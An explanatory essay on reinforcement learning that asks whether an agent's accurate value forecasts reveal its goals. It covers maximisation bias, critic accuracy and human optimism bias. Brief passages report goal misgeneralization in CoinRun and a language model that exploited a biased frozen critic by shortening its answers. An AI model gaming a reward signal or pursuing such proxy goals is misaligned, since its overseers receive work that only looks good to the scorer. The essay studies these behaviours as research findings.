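# Accurate value forecasts, optimism bias and goals: what an agent's good expectations show about what it wants

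## What does a value function predict, and how does that differ from a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that can act) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Reward is a number that the training process gives the agent based on what happens. Many such agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate is a forecast, but unlike a weather forecast, it predicts something that the agent's own behaviour helps cause. If an agent is good at getting something and its forecasts are accurate, it will predict that it gets that thing.

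This makes high forecasts hard to interpret. If a trained agent predicts good outcomes in nearly every situation, it may be biased towards good news, or its predictions may show what it wants, but the high forecasts alone don't establish either.

### A robot and a lamp

A robot has two chances to press a lamp switch. Each press lights the lamp with probability 0.9, and the lamp never lights unpressed. The robot presses, and if the lamp stays dark it presses again. Both presses fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so P(lit) = 0.99. Each press makes a click. Tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.3 whatever the robot does. Training rewarded the robot for a lit lamp and for dry weather, and gave it nothing for the click. (Rewarding a robot for the weather is a silly thing to do, but it helps to have an outcome that pays and that the robot cannot touch.)

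| Outcome | Rewarded in training? | Probability if the robot acts as usual | Probability if it never presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | yes | 0.99 | 0 |
| At least one click | no | 1 | 0 |
| Dry tomorrow | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The lamp and the click, unlike the weather, are controllable outcomes, meaning that their probability depends on what the agent does. The "acts as usual" column holds on-policy forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it does. The "never presses" column holds counterfactual-action predictions, which are about what would happen if the agent took actions it would not in fact choose.

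### From reward to value

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, that is whether the lamp is lit and how many chances remain. Its actions are pressing and waiting. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and in practice it is usually a trained network. The notation π(a|s) means the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

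The standard formulas appear in the book-length overview by Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*. The return from time t onwards is the sum of the rewards r, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The lamp episode is so short that γ can be 1.

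The value function is the average return from a state if the agent follows policy π throughout:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π chooses every action]

The action value is the average return if the agent takes one given action now and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, π chooses every later action]

The advantage is the difference between them, that is, how much the agent gains or loses by taking that one action and then going back to its usual ways:

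A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose a lit lamp and a dry day are each worth 1. At the start, V^π = 0.99 + 0.3 = 1.29. If the robot waits once and then returns to its policy, it has one press left, so Q^π(start, wait) = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the advantage of waiting is −0.09. After a failed first press, V^π drops to 1.2. If the robot waits then, it can no longer light the lamp, so the value of waiting is 0.3, all from the weather, and the advantage is −0.9. The weather adds 0.3 to every value, so it cancels out of every advantage.

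The superscript π is easy to skip over, and a good deal of confusion comes from skipping it. A state has no value until someone specifies a policy. For a robot that never presses, the accurate forecast from the same starting state is 0.3. Murphy accordingly separates policy evaluation, which computes the value of a policy as it stands, from policy optimisation, which looks for the best one. Evaluation averages over the actions that the policy would take:

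V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [R(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]]

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The equation for the optimal value function takes a maximum over actions, where this one takes an average.

A value function can also predict quantities other than reward. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) proposes building all of an agent's knowledge from "general value functions", which apply the same method to any signal and predict whether the agent will perceive something if it behaves a certain way. If the robot predicts clicks instead of reward, its forecast at the start is 1.1 clicks, because it is certain to press once and has a 0.1 probability of pressing again. Training never rewarded clicks, yet an accurate predictor gives a higher probability to hearing a click than to seeing the lamp lit.

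### How an agent learns the forecast

The simplest way to estimate V^π is Monte Carlo estimation, which runs the policy many times and averages the returns. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead of waiting for the end of each run. It moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Both methods learn from the agent's own behaviour, so if the policy nearly always lights the lamp, nearly all the runs in the data will include a lit lamp.

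On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy selects, while off-policy methods can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives PPO as a common example of an on-policy algorithm, which trains only on recently generated experience, and DQN and SAC as common off-policy algorithms, which can reuse old experience stored in a buffer.

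The learning method can change which policy a value estimate describes. Suppose that during training the robot picks its action at random one time in ten, to explore, and therefore presses at only 95% of its chances. The lamp then lights with probability of about 0.979, and an on-policy estimate settles there, which is correct for the policy the robot follows in training, lapses included. Q-learning, an off-policy method whose updates assume the best available action at the next step, approaches 0.99 from the same experience, which is correct for a policy that always takes the best action.

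In actor-critic methods such as PPO, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) learns to estimate the value function. The critic mainly steadies the actor's training by supplying a baseline, so that actions count as good or bad relative to the expected return. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes the critic as a function fitted to data collected under the policy, typically useful for optimising the actor "but not generally for decision-making". An engineer could delete such a critic after training without changing the agent's behaviour. That alone is a reason to hesitate before inferring an agent's goals from its critic, although the critic did help to shape the actor.

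### Predictors with and without the action

A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, and it usually takes the agent's action as an input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) writes the action-conditioned kind as p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation o given the history h and the current action a. It contrasts this with models that learn from observations alone, without the actions that produced them. Elementary probability connects the two:

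p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σₐ π(a|hₜ) p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a)

In this equation, π is the policy of whoever produced the recordings. If a predictor doesn't take the action as an input, its output depends on that policy. For the lamp, an action-conditioned model gives a 0.9 probability of light after a press and 0 after a wait. A model without the action input gives 0.9 for the next step and can't give a separate probability for light after a wait.

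Both kinds are in wide use. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classifies the video generator Sora, when used as a forecaster, and the base video models of Cosmos as passive predictors. GAIA-1, a driving model, is action-conditioned because it takes action tokens as input. Some systems start as passive predictors and become action-conditioned later. V-JEPA 2 first learns from video and then gets action-conditioned training for robot planning.

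A spectator model is a predictor that is trained on recordings of an agent's behaviour and never acts itself. One trained on films of the lamp robot will assign a probability of 0.99 to the lamp being lit. That forecast is not the spectator's goal, because the spectator has no effect on whether the lamp is lit. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), which describes a robot control system, notes that accurately predicting a future state is not enough to determine whether that state serves the task, and the system adds a separate goal-conditioned evaluation to its predictor.

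### What makes an outcome a goal

Textbooks often use "goal" and "reward" almost interchangeably. This habit rests on the "reward hypothesis", which proposes that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if it is true, it means only that some reward function can describe a given goal, not that a trained agent pursues the particular reward it was trained on.

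A goal is more usefully defined as an outcome for which the agent would change its actions if the usual ones stopped producing it. If someone cuts the wire from the switch and hangs a cord beside it that does light the lamp, a robot whose goal is a lit lamp will pull the cord, provided it can find out what the cord does. A robot whose goal is the click, or that has merely acquired a habit of pressing in front of dark lamps, will keep pressing. During training these robots behave identically. They have the same policy and therefore the same V^π, and all of them have an accurate forecast of 1.29. Pressing again after a failure doesn't distinguish them either, even though it looks persistent, because training instilled that response too.

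*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal theory on much the same idea. It distinguishes agents from other systems by whether they would switch to another policy if their actions came to have different effects. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Because of ice, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, a mouse that knows of the change and wants cheese goes left. By contrast, a rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to be the right size would not adapt if the pipe got wider.

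Kenton and colleagues raise a difficulty for trained networks. Most reinforcement-learning policies stop learning once training ends, so the policy stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. They conclude that the learned policy in general is not an agent by their definition, but that the policy together with its training process is, because training would have produced a different policy if the actions had worked differently. This seems right about the policy itself but a little too strict about behaviour, since a fixed policy can still contain different responses to different situations, such as pulling a cord if the switch is dead. Whether a trained network has a goal in the sense defined above then depends on how far its existing responses cover the failure in question.

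Psychologists have used a similar criterion for decades. According to Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal link to the outcome and to changes in the outcome's value. Habits are typically sensitive to neither. But they warn that failing a test of this sensitivity doesn't prove an action is a habit, since a confused or forgetful animal also fails. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, that the test that alters the causal link can also miss habits that are present.

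Another approach is to look for the goal in how the agent chooses its actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes internally represented goals to a policy if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent that plans with learned models, handles prediction and scoring separately. Its transition model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, its reward model scores the result, and the agent refines its plan towards the sequences that score best. If PlaNet has a goal, it is what the reward model favours, because the scores determine which plan the agent chooses. Better predictions don't change that goal, and if the reward model is biased, they can make the results worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

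Some researchers doubt that the question has an objective answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, even a rock, whose goal would be to roll downhill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that neither watching behaviour nor probing internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. Asking what would happen if the usual means failed rules out the rock, but part of the worry remains, because somebody still has to choose which failures to try and which alternatives to leave within reach. For example, a robot might pull a cord but never think of calling an electrician. A claim about a goal may therefore hold for some disruptions and not others, so it should come with the test that supports it.

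An agent can run past the state that its value function rates highest. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then gave the agent's value function, or critic, 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If the highest-rated state were the agent's goal, the agent would have been trying to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the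 wall.

Langosco and colleagues describe this as two different proxy objectives, "move to the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. A more modest explanation for the critic is that its high value at the wall was a good forecast in training, where an agent at the wall was about to touch the coin. The permeable wall then put the critic in a situation its training data had never covered. This single game shows that a critic's values and an agent's behaviour can conflict, but not how often they do.

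### Three readings of a favourable prediction

Suppose someone inspects the lamp robot and finds a unit that outputs 0.99 for a lit lamp before any press. The ordinary explanation is that this is an accurate on-policy forecast. The robot will press, press again if it has to, and the lamp will light about 99 times in 100.

The number might also come from optimism bias, a systematic tendency to predict good outcomes more often than they occur. If the switch wears out until each press works only 60% of the time, the true probability under the same policy falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and an output still at 0.99 is too high. A single outdated estimate like this is an error, but it is a sign of bias only if the estimates are consistently too high. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) describes a value estimate as optimistic when it exceeds the true value, and cites evidence of this bias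 in people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test.

The remaining possibility is that 0.99 is a preference prior, which is a goal written as a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent acts to make true. In that case, a designer or training has assigned a probability of 0.99 to the lamp being lit, and the robot presses to make the outcome match. A forecast, by contrast, would be 0.99 because the robot was expected to press.

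Counting how often the lamp lights will show whether an estimate is optimistic, but it cannot distinguish an accurate forecast from a preference prior that the robot can fulfil. In both cases the output is 0.99 and the lamp lights 99 times in 100.

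## When is a high value estimate accurate, and when is it too high?

A value estimate, however high, is accurate if it matches the average return over many runs of the same policy from the same state. If the average is lower than the estimate, the estimate is too high.

A single run is weak evidence of whether a value estimate is too high, because the estimate forecasts an average and individual returns vary around it. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares learned values with actual returns in a version of Tetris. The values were too high in games that ended early and too low in games that ran long, as accurate forecasts of an average should be. Checking only the games that went badly would make even accurate forecasts look optimistic.

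If the true probability of success is 0.5, the success rate over K runs typically misses it by about √(0.25/K), which is 0.11 for 20 runs and 0.03 for 256. A smaller gap between the value estimate and the observed success rate is only weak evidence that the estimate is wrong.

### Why fitting returns does not favour good news

A critic usually learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimate v and the returns G that the policy obtains from a state. The average loss and its slope are:

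L(v) = E[(v − G)²]

dL/dv = 2(v − E[G])

The slope of the expected squared loss is zero at v = E[G], which is the definition of V^π. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof for language-model critics. For the lamp alone, the return is 1 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the loss is 0.99(v − 1)² + 0.01v², which is lowest at v = 0.99. Estimates of 1 and 0.98 each add 0.0001 to that minimum, because the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

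The initial estimate doesn't matter either, given enough training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a language model that solves maths problems, where the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The critic's average prediction began at −5.5, an impossible return, and settled on the average return within about 20 training steps.

The proof assumes a fixed policy, real returns as targets, a function flexible enough to give every state its own value, and plenty of data. Real training departs from all four assumptions.

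The correct value estimate changes as the policy changes during training. A critic that lags behind the policy will estimate too low if the policy is improving and too high if it is getting worse. An extreme case is to freeze the critic and train the policy to raise the critic's output. When Li and colleagues used the frozen critic's raw score as the only reward, the language model shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, because the critic was biased towards short answers. The critic's overestimate of the model's true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

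Temporal-difference targets include the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, a practice called bootstrapping. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bootstrapping makes the targets less noisy but adds the critic's errors to them. These errors can be hard to see. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found that a critic appeared to fit its bootstrapped targets almost perfectly while training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier output, so fitting them well was little evidence that the critic predicted real outcomes accurately.

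These errors can also make estimates too low. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that critics that started as copies of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers, scored unfinished answers too low, especially near the beginning. The remedy was to train the critic under a fixed policy until it settled, which restores one of the proof's conditions.

Function approximation causes errors because a network uses the same parameters for every state, so correcting the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for others. It can even produce impossible values. Qi and colleagues saw an ordinary critic predict values outside the range from 0 to 1 when every possible return was 0 or 1, and they stabilised training by restricting the output to that range.

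Thin data leaves errors uncorrected. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, worked with DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model. Across 31 tasks, agents that learned only from another agent's recordings generally did worse than agents that gathered their own data. Their policies drifted towards places where the world model predicted high rewards that real runs did not deliver. In a simple maze, the typical square on the self-taught agent's path had been visited 650 times in the data, against 55 and 37 for two agents that learned from recordings. An agent that acts on an overestimate soon finds out. (Errors about actions that it never takes can last much longer.)

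### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

Those four problems can push estimates up or down. Taking a maximum pushes them up almost every time. Q-learning does this at each update, because its target is the reward plus the highest estimated action value in the next state:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose two actions, A and B, are both truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are four equally likely cases:

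| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.5 on average. This maximisation bias arises because taking the maximum tends to select the action with the most favourable error, and that error is then counted as value.

Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With ε and γ both equal to 1, that is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) recounts this result and also proves that, whatever the source of the errors, the highest estimate must exceed the true value if all actions in a state are equally good and the errors cancel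 out across them without all being zero.

Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. If both actions in an earlier state lead to the one in the table, their targets average 0.5 instead of 0. If new errors of +1 or −1 are added to those targets, the higher of the two estimates averages 1.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates, each learned from different experience. The agent uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example above, the agent still chooses the action with the higher error in the first set, but the second set's error for that action is independent and averages 0, so the bias disappears.

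Double Q-learning can also overcorrect. Suppose A is truly worth 1 and B is worth 0, with the same errors as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.25. With Double Q-learning, the first set of estimates ranks B above A in one case out of four, so the average value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. This is too low for an agent that always picks A, but it is exactly what an agent would earn on average if it chose using the first set of estimates.

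### Measurements on Atari games

DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, and its best-known test is a collection of old Atari video games. Van Hasselt and colleagues averaged its value estimates over long evaluation runs and compared them with the discounted returns that the trained agents obtained. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, but the size of the error varied widely. The games were deterministic, so the bias can arise without random events in the environment.

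In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. But in Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated values. If an agent overestimates every action's value by the same amount, it still chooses the same action because the ranking doesn't change.

Double DQN reduces the bias by choosing the action with the current network and estimating its value with an older copy, which DQN already keeps for computing targets. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score over the 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

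Ten years later, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured the same gap on 57 games and found that Double DQN's estimates were still too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The correction is incomplete because the older copy's errors resemble those of the current network. Their method trains two sets of estimates on different batches of data, with most of the network shared between them. It reduced the overestimate in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47.

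Using a separate network for each set of estimates lowered the values further, often below the returns the agent achieved. This version still beat Double DQN overall, but by 23%, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers. So the version with the lowest estimates did not perform best, and an agent's skill is a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Critics for robots and language models

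Actor-critic methods may not explicitly take a maximum over actions, but training the actor to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values can have much the same effect. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation in off-policy versions to uncertainty in the bootstrapped targets, and corrects it by lowering the targets in proportion to a measure of that uncertainty.

Measurements on physical robots are scarcer. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the critic of an existing method, HIL-SERL, overestimated value on all five tasks tested, by amounts ranging from 0.019 for picking up an object to 0.114 for inserting a part. I would not read much into the exact sizes, because the test used only poorly executed stretches of episodes that eventually succeeded with human help, so the returns do not come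 from the robot's policy alone.

Language models allow a cleaner test because the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a researcher can restart the model from any point in an answer as often as needed. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests PPO critics this way on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 256 continuations from each partial answer. The standard critic was overconfident where failure was likely. On partial answers with a true success probability below 0.5, its Brier score (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for a critic that learned by sorting returns into bins.

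The same work also contains weaker evidence of optimism. The advantage in this setting, which is the final outcome minus the critic's estimate, averaged −0.597 for failed answers and only +0.227 for successful ones. An accurate critic would produce the same imbalance if about 72% of the answers were correct, so the case for optimism depends on the comparison with repeated continuations.

Other measurements suggest that the main problem with these critics is that their estimates are too coarse. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, compared a PPO critic with a baseline that gives every point in an answer the average score of 40 attempts at the same problem. On about 5,000 partial answers, the critic's average error was 0.161 and the baseline's was 0.164. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so sampling noise accounts for part of both errors. The critic's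 output reflected how hard the problem was but gave little information about how well the current attempt was going.

The accuracy of a value estimate matters most just after a mistake. In one answer that Wang and colleagues examined, the language model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of finishing correctly dropped by 0.992, but the critic's estimate of that chance rose by 0.036. Because the estimate barely moved, it must have been far too low before the mistake or far too high after it. The critic got the direction of such changes right 50% of the time at the first check of the training run and 46% at the last, no better than chance.

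Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this "value flattening". They found it in language models and in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. With the training settings unchanged, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

Part of their explanation is that every point in an answer has the same training target, namely the final outcome R. For an answer with T points, estimates vₜ and average estimate v̄, the loss splits in two:

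(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. This penalty alone can't explain the critic's error, because with unlimited data and a fully flexible network the true values would still minimise the total loss. The penalty increases the error when the network can't easily distinguish neighbouring states, which in a language model differ by a single token (a word or part of a word). Training the critic on only three well-separated points per answer reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the answer.

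A flat critic, which predicts about the same value for every state, can be right on average while being too high in bad states and too low in good ones. Someone who tested it only in bad states would conclude that its estimates are too high in general.

### SARSA, Q-learning and the cliff

Even a critic with no errors at all can look optimistic. SARSA is an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Instead of the highest estimated value in the next state, its target uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

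r + γQ(s′, a′)

Like the on-policy estimate for the lamp robot that explored, SARSA's values therefore take the agent's random actions into account. SARSA also avoids most of the maximisation bias. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) adds zero-mean random noise to the action values, which raises Q-learning's targets but hardly affects SARSA's, because the errors average out. DQN's estimates had exploded in Asterix, but *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* shows a SARSA-type agent whose estimates in that game closely followed its returns through a whole episode. That agent was chosen as the best of its kind.

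Sutton and Barto compare the two methods in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent picks a random direction one time in ten, to explore.

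The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. Q-learning finds it and values the starting square at −13. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge, because its estimates include the penalty for occasionally stepping over the edge at random. As long as both agents keep exploring, the SARSA agent collects more reward.

A rough calculation shows that the Q-learning agent's actual average return is well below −13. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, it steps off with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. It passes all ten safely with probability 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78, so it falls about 0.29 times for every successful crossing. These falls lower its average return by about 29, to around −42, even without counting the steps it repeats after a fall.

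The estimate of −13 is exactly right for an agent that always takes the best action, but about 29 too high for the agent that is exploring. Maximisation bias plays no part in this error, because the grid is deterministic. Once exploration stops, the same estimate becomes accurate, while SARSA's estimate for its own route becomes too low.

The conditions under which the policy runs also affect whether a value estimate is accurate. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues stopped their language model after 1,024 tokens, when it normally needed several thousand, and fewer than 1% of its answers were complete. Only 21% of the answers that the critic scored above a fixed threshold were correct. The researchers then took answers written with a limit of 12,288 tokens, showed the critic only the first 1,024, and checked its scores against the full answers. Of the answers scored above the threshold,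 88% were correct, so the critic was forecasting whether the model would succeed if it had room to finish.

Nagarajan and colleagues define an estimate as too high only relative to the true value of a stated policy. Calling a critic "optimistic" has no definite meaning unless one also names the policy and the conditions it runs under.

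## Why does an accurate agent expect good results mainly where it has control?

The lamp robot expects light with probability 0.99 and a dry day with probability 0.3. Training rewarded both outcomes and both forecasts are accurate, yet only the first looks hopeful. The difference comes from the way an on-policy forecast averages over actions:

P^π(o|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(o|s, a)

This is the formula that linked predictors with and without the action input, with o now standing for any outcome. For the weather, P(o|s, a) is the same number for every action, so it can come out of the sum. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, and the policy drops out:

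P^π(o|s) = P(o|s) Σₐ π(a|s) = P(o|s)

However skilful the robot becomes, its accurate forecast for a dry day stays at 0.3.

For a controllable outcome, the sum is an average of unequal numbers, weighted by the policy. In a longer episode, *a* can stand for a whole plan. The trained robot puts all the weight on pressing whenever the lamp is dark. A robot that tosses a coin at each of the two chances puts a weight of 0.25 on that plan, 0.5 on pressing at only one chance, and 0.25 on never pressing. Its accurate forecast is therefore 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6975.

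Training for reward makes an agent more likely to choose plans that earn more reward. This raises the accurate forecast for a rewarded outcome that the plans affect, but does not change the forecast for the weather. The raised forecast can still be low. If each press worked only one time in ten, the best policy would light the lamp with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is below the forecast for a dry day.

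### Splitting a forecast into control and bias

To say how much of a hopeful forecast comes from control, one needs something to compare it with. Let ρ be a reference policy, such as the coin-tossing one, and let f be the probability that the agent's predictor actually gives. Then:

f − P^ρ = (P^π − P^ρ) + (f − P^π)

The first bracket is the control part, which is the real difference that the agent's policy makes. The second is the bias part, which is the error in the forecast. With the worn switch, whose presses work 60% of the time, both parts are above zero:

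| Case | Forecast f | Agent's policy, P^π | Coin-tossing policy, P^ρ | Control part | Bias part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, good switch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.6975 | 0.2925 | 0 |
| Lamp, worn switch | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Dry day, accurate forecast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry day, hopeful forecast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The size of the control part depends on the reference policy, but the bias part doesn't. If the reference is a robot that never presses the switch, the control part is 0.99 for the lamp with a good switch. Measuring the control part requires running both the reference policy and the agent's own, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with people.

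Unrewarded outcomes can also have a control part. The coin-tossing robot makes at least one click with probability 0.75, so the unrewarded click has a control part of 0.25. This is one reason not to infer a goal from this pattern.

The same split works for values. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the return from a single run into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of chance events in the environment (luck). If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the winner had better luck, but both choices of numbers had the same expected return. Luck averages out to zero, which leaves an older result known as the policy improvement lemma:

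V^π(s) − V^ρ(s) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ A^ρ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The control part is the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions over the reference policy, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. For the lamp alone, a first press followed by coin-tossing has a value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945, which is 0.2475 above the coin-tosser's average. One time in ten the robot needs a second press, whose advantage is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. The total is 0.2475 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.2925, as before. The weather adds nothing to the sum because it cancels out of every advantage.

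### Human optimism about controllable events

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones. This difference varied with how much control they thought they had over an event.

A student who drives carefully may really be less likely than average to crash, but differences between students, including differences in what they do, should cancel out across a whole class, which can't be below its own average. Studies of this type usually ask for an answer from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), and count a group average below zero for a bad event as optimism.

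The link with perceived control has held up well as a correlation. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control showed more of the bias, although the strength of the link varied with nationality, with whether the participants were students, with their risk status and with the way the study measured the bias. An earlier version of the analysis, with 21 studies, put the correlation at 0.49, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*

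That correlation could come from error or from real control. The comparison a person makes has three parts, where f is again a stated probability and P a true one:

f_self − f_other = (P_self − P_other) + (f_self − P_self) − (f_other − P_other)

The first bracket is a real difference in risk, the second is an error about oneself, and the third is an error about other people. Researchers can't separate the three if they only ask people to compare their own risk with other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd therefore looked for studies that collected separate estimates for oneself and for others, and found that perceived control mainly changes the estimate people make for themselves. Among 84 Dutch high school students, for example, a general belief in being in control correlated at −0.33 with their estimates of their own risk and at 0.05 with their estimates of others' risk.

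Such a person may be overconfident or may take real precautions, and we can only tell which from data on actual risk. The few studies with such data suggested that the bias came more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also noted that, as of 2001, no published experiment had manipulated control and measured the effect on the bias. Without such an experiment, it is hard to rule out that people feel in control of an event because their risk is low.

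### Optimism from people who make no mistakes

Harris and Hahn (2011) argued in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that even an optimistic group average isn't safe evidence of bias, because unbiased people can produce one. Their thought experiment uses people who know their own future. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer, and they would answer +3. The other 94% know they won't get it and might answer −1, since their risk of zero is only a little below the average risk of 6%. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which looks like optimism although everybody is right. For the average answer to be zero, the 6% would have to answer more than +15, but the scale stops at +3.

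A better scale would still leave two problems. Random samples underrepresent a small minority more often than they overrepresent it, so a sample of 100 may well include only five future patients, which moves the average to −0.8. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, because errors near the bottom of a probability scale have more room to go up than down.

Suppose everyone believes the average risk of a disease is 12% when it is really 6%. Each person also knows whether they have some warning sign, such as a family history, that is present in 80% of future patients and 20% of other people. By Bayes' rule, those with the sign put their own risk at 35%, and those without it put theirs at 3.3%. Because the disease is rarer than people think, only 23.6% have the sign, and the average estimate of one's own risk is 10.8%. This is below the 12% that people give for the average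 person, so they look optimistic, but it is well above the true 6%, so they are too pessimistic.

People can accurately expect better-than-average results only if they know something that sets them apart from the average, and control gives them such knowledge. The average risk of lung cancer covers both smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker has good grounds for claiming a below-average risk. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, conclude that people should appear more optimistic about controllable events even if nobody engages in wishful thinking.

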